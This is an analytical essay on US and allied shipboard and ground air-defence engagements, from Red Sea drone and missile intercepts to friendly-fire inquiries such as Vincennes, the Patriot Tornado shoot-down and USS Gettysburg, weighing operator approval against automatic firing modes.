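In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, head of the US Navy's surface forces, disclosed what its ships had fired over 15 months. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* lists 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 of the newer SM-6, 20 missiles of two other types and 160 shells from five-inch guns.

That makes 380 rounds, but *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) also gives 380 as the number of engagements. This is almost certainly a mix-up, since a gun usually needs several shells for one target. If each gun engagement took four shells, the 160 shells would account for 40 engagements and the missiles for at most 220 more.

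McLane also spoke of more than 400 targets. Navy Matters' *Red Sea Weapon Expenditure* (2025), a blog post, points out that this is more than the number of rounds fired. The figure could still be right if it includes targets that fighter jets destroyed. The post also points out that the list leaves out Phalanx, which had fired at least once.

Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, counted attacks instead. Over the same 15 months the Houthis attacked US warships 170 times and merchant ships 140 times, and US forces shot down 480 drones, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025). A year earlier Cooper had said only a small share of the attacks were aimed at Navy ships. Either the Houthis aimed a larger share at warships during 2024 or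 the Navy changed how it counted attacks.

These totals don't show how often the ships missed, but one destroyer's record gives a hint. USS Thomas Hudner fired at least 23 Standard Missiles while defending Israel in June 2025 and had at least nine confirmed kills. Nine kills from 23 missiles is 39%, but both numbers are minimums, so the true rate per missile could be higher or lower. The share of targets destroyed could also be well above the rate per missile, because ships often fire two missiles at one target.

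### Carney: 19 targets in ten hours

The destroyer USS Carney fought the first large engagement, which began at about four in the afternoon on 19 October 2023. *USS Carney* (Rooney, 2024), an article for the Navy based on interviews with the crew, reports that a voice on the intercom ordered everyone off the open decks. Justin Parker, a radar technician, had never heard that order before. Parker then heard missiles launching and the five-inch gun firing, and knew that no drill was due that day.

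Ten hours later Carney had shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles, an average of one every 32 minutes. The targets did not arrive evenly, and several may have come close together. But the average pace was much slower than in the saturation attacks for which Aegis crews write their most automatic rules.

Carney's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, later described the steps for the fastest threat, a ballistic missile. The crew checked whether the missile was inbound and whether their weapons could reach it, then made sure that nobody was on deck. "Honestly from start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds," Robertson told reporters (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). He also said that he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers. This suggests that one of them sometimes had to act for him, because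 nine seconds is too short to wake the captain and explain the situation.

Commander Justin Smith, captain of another destroyer, USS Mason, gave CBS a similar figure in early 2024. He said his crew could see a ballistic missile one to two minutes away, which left him 9 to 15 seconds to decide, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Cooper put the missile's speed at about 3,000 miles an hour (1,340 metres a second), so it would travel about 20 km in those 15 seconds.

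### Gravely: the last few seconds

On 30 January 2024, at about 11:30 p.m. Yemeni time, the Houthis fired one anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024) did not name the weapon Gravely used or its mode. The next day, four officials told CNN that the missile had come within a mile of the ship and that Gravely had destroyed it with Phalanx. A senior defence official confirmed this to Navy Times (2024).

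Carl Schuster, a retired US Navy captain, estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour (268 metres a second). He thought Phalanx fired for two to three seconds and destroyed the missile about four seconds before it would have hit, according to Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. The Navy has published no times, so the table is a reconstruction based on his estimates, the ranges for Phalanx and the 25 km radar horizon used earlier.

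| Time to impact | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 93 s | 25 km | A missile near the waves comes over the horizon |
| 48 s | 12.9 km | Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at this distance or farther out |
| 35 s | 9.3 km | Phalanx's tracking radar can lock on |
| 14 s | 3.7 km | Phalanx can open fire |
| 6–7 s | 1.6–1.9 km | Phalanx opens fire |
| 4 s | 1.1 km | The missile breaks up |

The crew therefore had perhaps a minute and a half in all, including about 40 seconds after the missile passed the point where destroyers had stopped earlier ones. The largest gap in the account is what the crew did in those 40 seconds. Jan van Tol, a retired warship captain, suggested to Navy Times that the missile may have flown too low for the crew to see it early, or the ship may have fired its five-inch gun and missed. The official would not explain why the longer-range weapons had failed to stop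 the missile.

Nobody has said who gave the order to fire, or whether anyone did. The gun cannot have been in stand-by, because it would not have fired in that mode. Automatic mode seems likely for a missile so close, but the timing does not prove it. If Phalanx could have opened fire at 3.7 km but did so at 1.9 km or less, seven or eight seconds passed between the two points. A sailor in manual mode could have used that time to see "recommend fire" and press the button. Or the computer may have held fire until the missile reached the range it had calculated to be best.

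It is not certain that the missile was aimed at Gravely. CENTCOM did not specify the target, though a Houthi spokesman confirmed an attack on the ship, according to The Maritime Executive. Carrier Strike Group Two's press release on the ship's return that July, *USS Gravely Returns from Unprecedented Deployment* (2024), did not mention the Phalanx shot.

The shot is nonetheless the best public evidence that Phalanx works in combat at sea, although the target was a single, fairly slow missile. Schuster estimated that about 2% of the debris from such a missile might reach the ship, compared with up to 70% for a supersonic one. The crew might therefore suffer casualties even if the gun hit a faster missile.

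### Diamond: seven drones and one gunner

Three weeks earlier, on the night of 9 January, the Houthis had launched their largest attack up to then. Carrier jets, three American destroyers and Britain's HMS Diamond shot down 18 drones, two cruise missiles and a ballistic missile, according to a CENTCOM count reported by Warships IFR. Diamond destroyed seven of the drones.

Diamond's crew had plenty of warning. Lieutenant Freddy Hamblin, an officer of the watch, told the Royal Navy (2024) that the crew were expecting a large drone attack when he came on duty after sunset. He felt the apprehension build as the drones closed in, then saw the sky light up as the American ships began firing. The published accounts do not give the distances at which Diamond fired, but a drone flying at 50 metres a second takes more than eight minutes to cover 25 km, so the crew probably had minutes to follow each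 one. The Royal Navy (2025) wrote that each of Diamond's actions lasted "a matter of seconds" after many hours on watch.

Forces News, a British military news service, said that when Diamond fires missiles at night, the captain is in the operations room, where the crew control the engagement. The captain, Commander Pete Evans, therefore probably gave the order or had authorised someone else to give it. The Royal Navy has not disclosed which mode Sea Viper was in, or whether Evans's crew approved each missile separately.

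Able Seaman M. Winton shot down a drone with one of Diamond's 30 mm cannons, which he fired without help from targeting technology. Forces News reported that he picked out the small, low target in the dark, from a ship moving at high speed, as the drone headed for a merchant vessel. This was very probably on 9 January too, since The Maritime Executive described Diamond using guns that night. It is one of the few engagements of the campaign in which it is certain how the weapon was operated, with a sailor doing everything from identifying the drone to aiming the gun.

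Diamond shot down a ninth drone in late January with a Sea Viper missile. In April it destroyed a Houthi missile that was the fastest target any British ship or aircraft had engaged. The crew would have had far less time to respond to it than to the drones, but the published accounts give even less detail about what they did in that time.

### Thomas Hudner: testing a drone's intent

Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026), which relied on an anonymous Navy official, gives the fullest account of how a crew decided that a target was hostile. On the night of 15 June 2025, several unidentified drones circled USS Thomas Hudner at 7,500 feet (about 2,300 metres) in the eastern Mediterranean off Israel.

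Most of the drones kept their distance. After some time, one dropped several thousand feet and accelerated towards the ship. The crew turned the ship sharply several times to see what the drone would do, then assumed it was hostile. They fired an Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile (ESSM), which has a shorter range than the SM-2, and hit the drone less than a mile away. They only then discovered a second drone close behind it, already too near for the ship's missiles. The five-inch gun hit the second drone with its third shot, a few hundred feet from the ship.

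If the second drone was also about a mile away when the first blew up and was flying at 50 metres a second, the crew had about 32 seconds before it could reach the ship. The gun fires roughly one shell every three seconds, so three shots took at least six of those seconds.

By turning the ship, the crew could test whether the drone changed course to follow them. Phalanx's criteria for firing automatically could not have replaced this test, because they can show only that something is approaching and could hit the ship. But the test took time and let the drone come within a mile.

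Naval News wrote that the ship's "combat management system" decided to use the gun on the second drone. Taken literally, that means a computer chose the weapon and perhaps fired it, but the phrase may equally be a loose description of the sailors at the consoles. The account does not include the Aegis setting, so the part of the engagement where automation mattered most is the least clear.

### Why people approved the shots

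Captains and sailors who have described these fights nearly always describe people deciding whether to fire. This is fairly good evidence that a person approved most shots, but it isn't proof, since a captain who had activated an automatic firing rule might well also speak of "my decision".

The crews usually had the time. Most interceptions involved only one or two targets at once, Navy Times noted from CENTCOM's statements, and van Tol said the Houthi weapons did not seem very high-performance. The crews also learned when to expect attacks. Rear Admiral Mark Miguez, who commanded the carrier group in the Red Sea, told CBS that a missile often followed five or ten minutes after a reconnaissance drone appeared. Crews who noticed this pattern could be at their consoles with the target's likely direction in mind.

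Automatic firing would have saved Smith his 9 to 15 seconds out of the minute or two available for a ballistic missile, which could matter if the first interceptor missed. But it would also have put friendly aircraft at risk. Even with people involved, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024.

The ships also had to protect other ships. Phalanx is designed to engage targets that could hit its own ship, so it may not fire on a missile heading for a tanker five kilometres away. An Aegis rule could cover the tanker, but it would have to apply to a much larger area, with more friendly aircraft in it. Crews also checked things that the radar data did not show. Robertson's sailors, for example, had to be sure that nobody was standing on deck before a missile left the ship.

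### Settings that changed during the campaign

The US Navy began studying its engagements almost at once. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, commander of the centre that develops tactics for surface ships, said the centre set up a round-the-clock watch to help crews after Carney's first fight (Eckstein, 2024, *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*). Each ship sent in a "storyboard" of what its crew thought had happened and the data its radars and combat system had recorded. Specialists from the Navy, Johns Hopkins University and Lockheed Martin reviewed both.

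They sent back advice on tactics and on how to configure a ship's systems, which could go out immediately, and changes to the Aegis software, which took longer. Sailors of the Abraham Lincoln carrier group tried the software changes in training before the Navy installed them on ships in the Middle East. By March 2024, some ships there had updates to help defend against drones. Marks called the improvement significant but would not describe it.

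The process later became fast enough to help a ship heading into combat. Cooper said that USS Stockdale had used analysis from San Diego at least three times in the six to nine hours before it came under attack in November 2024, to adjust its radar and tactics. When Stockdale and another destroyer crossed the Gulf of Aden at the end of that month, they destroyed three ballistic missiles, three drones and a cruise missile, according to CENTCOM (2024). This does not show how much the adjustments helped, because ships without them had also stopped most attacks.

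Radar tuning involves a trade-off. In a hypothetical case, a radar set to ignore anything slower than 60 metres a second would keep flocks of birds off the screen, but also a drone flying at 50. Lowering the limit to 40 would show the drone, along with some helicopters and light aircraft. Operators would then have more objects to identify, and more objects could trigger any automatic rule.

No official has said that crews also rewrote the criteria for automatic firing. Marks described the changes in tactics as "kind of in the margins". Evans said, without giving examples, that Diamond had amended some tactics and procedures for a new type of threat, according to Forces News' *Drone-killer HMS Diamond tweaked tactics to down waves of Houthi attacks*.

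Sam Tangredi, a professor at the US Naval War College, saw a danger in depending on outside help. He told Defense One that a good captain expects that the technology may fail when needed, and already knows what to do when "the missile doesn't come out of the box".

### Guns against cheap drones

A Standard Missile can cost as much as $4 million, while some Houthi drones cost about $10,000. When CBS asked Smith whether that was worth it, he replied that he could not put a price on his sailors' safety. Any single shot was surely worth the money, since the drone could have killed people aboard a ship worth far more than the missile. The stronger objection is that the missiles run out. According to Janes, Rear Admiral Pyle said in 2024 that the Navy had spent a billion dollars on munitions since the previous October and needed the ability to reload.

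Robertson made the same point about Carney, whose missiles were "not an endless pew-pew-pew magazine". His crew found that some targets were predictable enough for the five-inch gun. A shell takes at least six seconds to fly five kilometres, and in that time a drone at 50 metres a second travels 300 metres. The gun's computer can aim at where the drone will be if it flies straight, but the shell will miss if the drone turns.

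To use the gun, the crew also had to let the drone come closer than they would have with a missile. A slow drone takes five minutes to fly from 20 km to 5 km. During that time, somebody has the added task of judging whether it is still behaving predictably and whether to fire a missile instead.

The US Navy's newest small gun mount, the Mk 38 Mod 4, follows the same approach. Its 30 mm cannon fires a heavier shell that does more damage than the 25 mm shell of earlier versions. An operator inside the ship aims it through a camera and, against a slow drone, has time to look at the picture before firing. Unlike Phalanx, it is not designed to find and shoot down targets by itself. The accounts of the Red Sea fighting do not credit the new mount with any kills. The best combat evidence for a gun of this size is still Winton's shot, made with an older mount and without a camera.

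### The war with Iran

In 2026, US ships near the Strait of Hormuz fought Iran itself, which has more and better missiles than the Houthis, but the evidence from this fighting is thinner. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the destroyer USS Spruance returned in November from a 12-month deployment in which it destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles. No published account describes how its crew did this. In June, CENTCOM announced that US forces had shot down two drones threatening shipping in the strait, but in the statement quoted in Space War's *US says it destroyed two Iran drones targeting Hormuz shipping*, it did not say whether a ship or an aircraft had fired.

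The two sides also disagree about whether Iranian missiles hit American ships. In September Iran's Revolutionary Guards said their ballistic missiles had hit two Aegis destroyers and caused significant damage. CENTCOM replied that one warship had been attacked twice in two days, had "successfully evaded" the missiles and had no casualties, according to Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026). The American version is more believable on this point, because the Guards gave no details and a badly damaged destroyer is hard to hide for long. But "evaded" could mean that the crew shot the missiles down, jammed them or steered out of the way, or that the missiles would have missed anyway. The episode therefore can't be counted as a successful interception.

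Merchant ships have fared worse than the warships guarding them. At least 15 commercial vessels under US Navy protection were hit while leaving the strait, according to a New York Times report of 2 December summarised in *The US Navy Has a Problem* (2026). This is the closest public figure to a count of failures. It does not show how many of the weapons a destroyer tried to stop, how many came too close to the merchant ship for anyone to react, or whether a more automatic setting would have prevented any of the hits.

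## What investigations of mistaken and missed engagements show

The missile hits on merchant ships near Hormuz are too recent for a published inquiry, but the US Navy reconstructed an earlier attack in the Gulf almost minute by minute. Such inquiries can often establish what is unclear from the Red Sea accounts, such as which mode a weapon was in and who decided to fire, but their quality varies a lot. The Navy blacked out much of its latest report, and the public accounts of three Phalanx accidents are only a few sentences long.

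### Stark: a gun in stand-by

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the central Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The U.S. Navy inquiry gives these approximate times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:50 p.m. | The Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet |
| 8:58 p.m. | The captain leaves the bridge for his cabin |
| 9:01 p.m. | A radar operator picks up the jet |
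| 9:03 p.m. | The operator asks to warn the pilot, 43 nautical miles away; the tactical action officer says to wait |
| 9:05 p.m. | The jet turns towards the ship, 32.5 miles away; nobody notices |
| 9:07 p.m. | The jet fires its first missile; the tactical action officer notices the turn |
| 9:08 p.m. | The jet fires again; Stark sends two radio warnings |
| 9:09 p.m. | A lookout reports a missile; both missiles hit |

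The radar displayed the jet correctly throughout. The watch had assumed it would fly past and were busy collecting data for a routine report about it. Staff officers had briefed the ship on the danger of an indiscriminate attack, and the rules of engagement included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

The crew fired no weapons and launched no decoys. Phalanx stayed in stand-by, so it could neither fire nor recommend firing. The senior technician on watch had let the Phalanx operator leave without telling the tactical action officer, and the operator was still away 19 minutes later. An ensign sent to take over the weapons console found the ship's second-in-command sitting at it and had to ask him to get up.

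Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the gun was in manual, but an official quoted in the Associated Press' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* objected that in manual it "should have provided alarms". The inquiry's published chronology includes no such alarm, which is consistent with the gun being in stand-by. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* states that the crew put it in stand-by at about 9:08, but the inquiry, which had access to the crew's testimony, found that it was in stand-by during the entire attack.

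Automatic mode might have saved Stark, but its Phalanx gun had been failing a routine test on and off because of a badly connected wire in the circuit that measures the gun's elevation. The crew had not fired it for eight weeks, partly because they wrongly believed that they could do so only in approved gunnery areas. Phalanx also stands near the stern on frigates of this class. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow and Stark never turned, so its superstructure may have blocked the gun.

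Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the inquiry, concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The combat system included the ship's missiles, its larger gun and its decoys as well as Phalanx. All of them depended on somebody deciding, in the four minutes after the jet turned, that it might attack.

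### Three Phalanx accidents

On 10 October 1989, the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx gun at a target drone off the US East Coast and hit it. As the wreckage fell towards the sea, the gun's computer still treated it as a threat and fired again. Some of the bullets struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

The error came in the last step of the engagement sequence, assessing the result. A drone that comes down in one large piece may not change speed and direction abruptly enough for Phalanx to count it as killed, and it may still be approaching the ship. The gun's criteria don't include what lies behind the target, so only the people who planned the exercise could have kept Iwo Jima out of the line of fire.

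During the Gulf War, on 25 February 1991, Iraq fired anti-ship missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal-coated fibres that reflects radar waves and draws missiles away. The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode. Its gun fired at the chaff, and four bullets hit Missouri, without causing serious injury. (The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down one of the Iraqi missiles.)

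Chaff looks like a target on radar, so it drew fire from a friendly gun in much the way it was meant to draw an enemy missile. The public accounts do not explain how the chaff met Phalanx's speed criterion for targets. Someone looking out from Jarrett's deck might have recognised the cloud, but in automatic mode the gun could fire without anyone checking the target.

On 4 June 1996, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri during an exercise in the Pacific. The ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 had left its engagement area.

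The officer gave the order perhaps half a minute too early. To use illustrative figures, an aircraft flying at 130 metres a second and towing a target three kilometres behind it passes the ship 23 seconds before the target does. Until then the aircraft is the nearer of two inbound objects, and Phalanx has no way to identify the intended target. Once the aircraft has passed, it is outbound and the computer rejects it. The officer had approved firing only at the towed target, but the gun applied its criteria to everything in range.

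### Vincennes: the right data and the wrong report

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, an Airbus A300, killing all 290 people aboard.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared what the crew said with what Aegis had recorded. The recordings show the aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet (3,700 metres) at about 380 knots, but sailors in the combat information center reported it descending towards the ship at about 450 knots.

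The crew had also identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. Its transponder was sending an ordinary civilian code, but one sailor reported a military code. The investigators thought the sailor had probably left the IFF equipment set to the distance of the airport after the airliner had flown on, so the equipment picked up the reply of a military aircraft on the ground.

The display made the error about altitude easier to make. The large screens the officers watched did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it as a number on a small panel and compare one reading with the next to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. They did this in a noisy room while the ship turned hard and fired its guns at the boats.

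Captain Will Rogers had considered firing when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but waited until it was about ten miles away while his crew repeated their radio warnings. During the extra minute, he received more reports of a descending fighter, although each new altitude reading was higher than the last. The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed. They attributed the false reports mainly to stress and expectation, and judged that Rogers had acted prudently given what he believed.

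Scharre's argument that a well-written automatic rule would have spared the airliner is consistent with these numbers. The invented rule described earlier, for example, allows fire only on tracks faster than 250 metres a second and lower than 1,000 metres. Flight 655 was flying at about 195 metres a second and at almost four times the height limit. But the crew in 1988 feared an F-14, and a rule written to catch one at medium height might well have included the airliner.

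David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, had the same aircraft on radar and correctly decided that it was not a threat.

### Patriot: a landing aircraft that matched a missile

Patriot is the US Army's long-range air-defence system. Each battery has one large radar and several launchers, which soldiers direct from consoles in a control van. In semi-automatic mode, normally used against aircraft, the computer tracks an object, classifies it and recommends an engagement, but an operator must order the launch. In automatic mode, the computer engages anything it has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it. This mode is mainly for ballistic missiles, which leave operators very little time to act.

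The computer classifies the object in both modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator can veto the launch but usually sees a symbol on a screen rather than the aircraft.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British board of inquiry's findings, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2004, state that the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home on radar transmissions, so the crew had reason to think it was aimed at their own radar. They were allowed to fire in self-defence and had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, got no reply and launched.

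The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. Criteria that cover a wider range of speeds and descent angles also match more ordinary flights, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent to land. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

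The fear behind the criterion had some basis. A day later, the pilot of an American F-16, believing that an enemy radar had locked on to the aircraft, fired a real anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery and hit its radar.

The board thought that the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power without giving the pilots a clear warning. The battery could challenge aircraft in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1. The board thought this made the accident more likely, though a Mode 1 challenge would have helped only if the fault had left that part of the transponder working.

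The crew also lacked battalion headquarters' picture of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through another battery. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* similarly summarizes the inquiries as finding failures on all sides.

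### Patriot again: a launcher made ready

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk over central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre's *Army of None* gives the fullest public account. The system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because nearby radars were interfering with one another. An officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending to prepare for a shot, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

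So a person took the last step before the launch without approving the launch. The same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. The officer may not have known which mode the system was in, or may have known but not connected the mode with the order.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in January 2005. It judged the system a success against actual missiles. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight definite successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

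Those numbers make mistakes very hard to avoid. If each shoot-down counts as one engagement, Patriot had 11 engagements in all, and two of them, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Measured against 41,000 sorties, two shoot-downs is a rate of about one in 20,000. An operator who saw the system recommend an engagement therefore had much more reason to doubt it than the error rate per sortie implies.

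The task force found that Mode 4 IFF had performed poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught operators to trust the software. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 there were many friendly aircraft in the sky. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

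### Gettysburg: an identity lost on the way

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile hit its target moments after the jet's two aviators ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths, perhaps 20 to 35 metres, behind the second jet.

The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Gettysburg commanded the carrier group's air defence but had been back in the Red Sea for only a few days. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The Houthis responded to those strikes with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

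Several sources of information about friendly aircraft had failed or weakened:

- Link 16, the data network through which aircraft report their own positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening and was unreliable after it came back.
- Gettysburg's IFF had been failing on and off, sometimes showing old replies or not matching replies to tracks.
- The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar while their helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots.
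- The radar aircraft overhead, an E-2D, had trouble with its own radar.

The sailors on watch did not know about the IFF fault, and observers aboard Gettysburg thought that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew then identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Because the ship's own IFF was failing, the lack of a reply was almost no evidence that a jet was hostile.

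Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the Aegis system automatically challenges a target before any missile launch. It uses Mode 5, the newest encrypted mode of identification friend or foe (IFF), and will not fire if the right answer comes back. Eyer wrote that faults in the Aegis software had held up IFF replies, position reports from Link 16 and reports from the sailors who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. He wrote that one of those sailors had recognised the jet but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report never got through.

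Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the investigation came out, so the details about individual sailors are uncertain, but the published findings support the broader point. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

The captain decided to fire, and the investigators called his decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available". They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain a clear one. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*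 (2025) also blames a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior seems to be making a mistake.

The investigators judged Gettysburg's captain by the information his crew and ship could have had. This was a stricter standard than the one applied in 1988 to Rogers, whom investigators judged by what his crew told him. Rogers would probably have failed the stricter standard too, since his ship's computer had the aircraft's correct altitude.

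People also failed to stop the attack once it had begun. Someone on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The crew fired the second missile about a minute after the first, so an immediate order might have prevented the second launch. The crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

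### Shoot-downs in the 2026 war with Iran

American officials have confirmed two more cases, though neither has a published inquiry. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an Iranian attack. All six aviators survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests ground-based missiles, and some early commentators looked for a fault in an automatic system.

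It is more likely that a pilot shot down the F-15s. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the episode who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. TWZ relayed a similar report from The Wall Street Journal and noted that the damage to one of the jets was consistent with an attack from the air. A former US fighter pilot found the episode "perplexing", because pilots learn to challenge an aircraft by IFF and then look at it before firing. Officials have not confirmed who fired. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the cause only as friendly fire.

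On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot ejected and is in good condition. An American official confirmed that US forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), but it is not clear whether anything hit it (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Central Command is still investigating and has not said what type of aircraft fired or how its crew identified the target.

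The Pentagon's spokesman said two days later that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term doesn't describe Yūgiri's accident well, because the gunnery officer had chosen the right target.

### Where the errors arose

The table sorts the cases by cause. Some of the entries are judgements, particularly for the Phalanx accidents.

| Case | Main source of the error | What else contributed | Did a person approve the shot? |
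|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Human judgment: the watch expected the jet to fly past | Mode: Phalanx in stand-by | No shot |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Human judgment: false reports of height and identity | Display: no altitude on the large screens | Yes |
| El Paso, 1989 | Criteria: a falling drone still counted as a threat | Human judgment: another ship in the line of fire | Apparently not the second burst |
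| Jarrett, 1991 | Sensor: chaff looked like a target | Mode: automatic | No |
| Yūgiri, 1996 | Human judgment: the order came too early | Criteria: the towing aircraft qualified | Yes, but for the towed target |
| Tornado, 2003 | Criteria: too broad for the actual threat | Sensor: no IFF reply | Yes |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Sensor: a missile track with no missile | Mode: automatic, with launchers made ready | No |
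| Gettysburg, 2024 | Sensor: IFF and data-link faults | Human judgment and display | Yes |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Probably, if a pilot fired |
| F-16, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### Does approval prevent these errors?

Requiring a person's approval doesn't prevent all mistaken attacks. The table lists seven, excluding the two cases from 2026, and a person approved four of them. Those four attacks killed 292 of the 294 people who died in the seven. Nearly all of the dead were aboard one airliner.

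But this is a list of failures, so operator approval could look useless here even if it worked very well. Suppose a system wrongly recommends firing on 100 friendly aircraft and its operators refuse 95 times. Investigators would examine only the five shoot-downs and find that a person had approved every one. Refusals seldom lead to an inquiry. Carlson's judgement aboard Sides is known mainly because another ship's captain made the opposite one, and the published accounts do not explain why Gettysburg's crew held fire on the third jet.

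The approved shots show that a person's approval adds little when their information comes through the same part that has failed. The crew that fired on the Tornado had the computer's symbol and a failed IFF challenge, and almost no other information to weigh against them. Gettysburg's captain relied on a picture of the sky that was missing the same IFF and Link 16 data the computer lacked. Some people aboard Gettysburg seem to have had information from other sources, but it did not reach the captain in time.

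### Does automation cause them?

Two of the cases would not have happened without automatic firing, and a third probably would not have. In semi-automatic mode, the order to make the Patriot launchers ready would not have launched a missile at White's F/A-18. Without automatic firing, a sailor would have had to press a button before Jarrett's gun fired and before El Paso's fired its second burst, though a sailor who saw only "recommend fire" might have pressed it anyway.

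The other cases don't fit this pattern. Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly, but people reported it wrongly. Stark's most automatic weapon was in stand-by. If a Kuwaiti pilot did shoot down the F-15Es, the attacker was a person who could have flown closer to look at them.

"Automation" also covers several functions that can fail separately. The people who shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire themselves, but a computer had labelled the aircraft as a missile. If Eyer is right about Gettysburg, the ship's computer should have blocked the shot, and an automatic check that worked better would have overruled the captain and saved the jet. A ban on automatic firing would not have changed either outcome.

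Delaying fire would also carry a risk, which the Tornado case shows most clearly. The board thought that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft. But if the symbol had been correct and the target had been a missile, the same delay could have let it reach the battery's radar. The crew had about a minute to work out whether the target was an aircraft or a missile.

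## What research on operators shows

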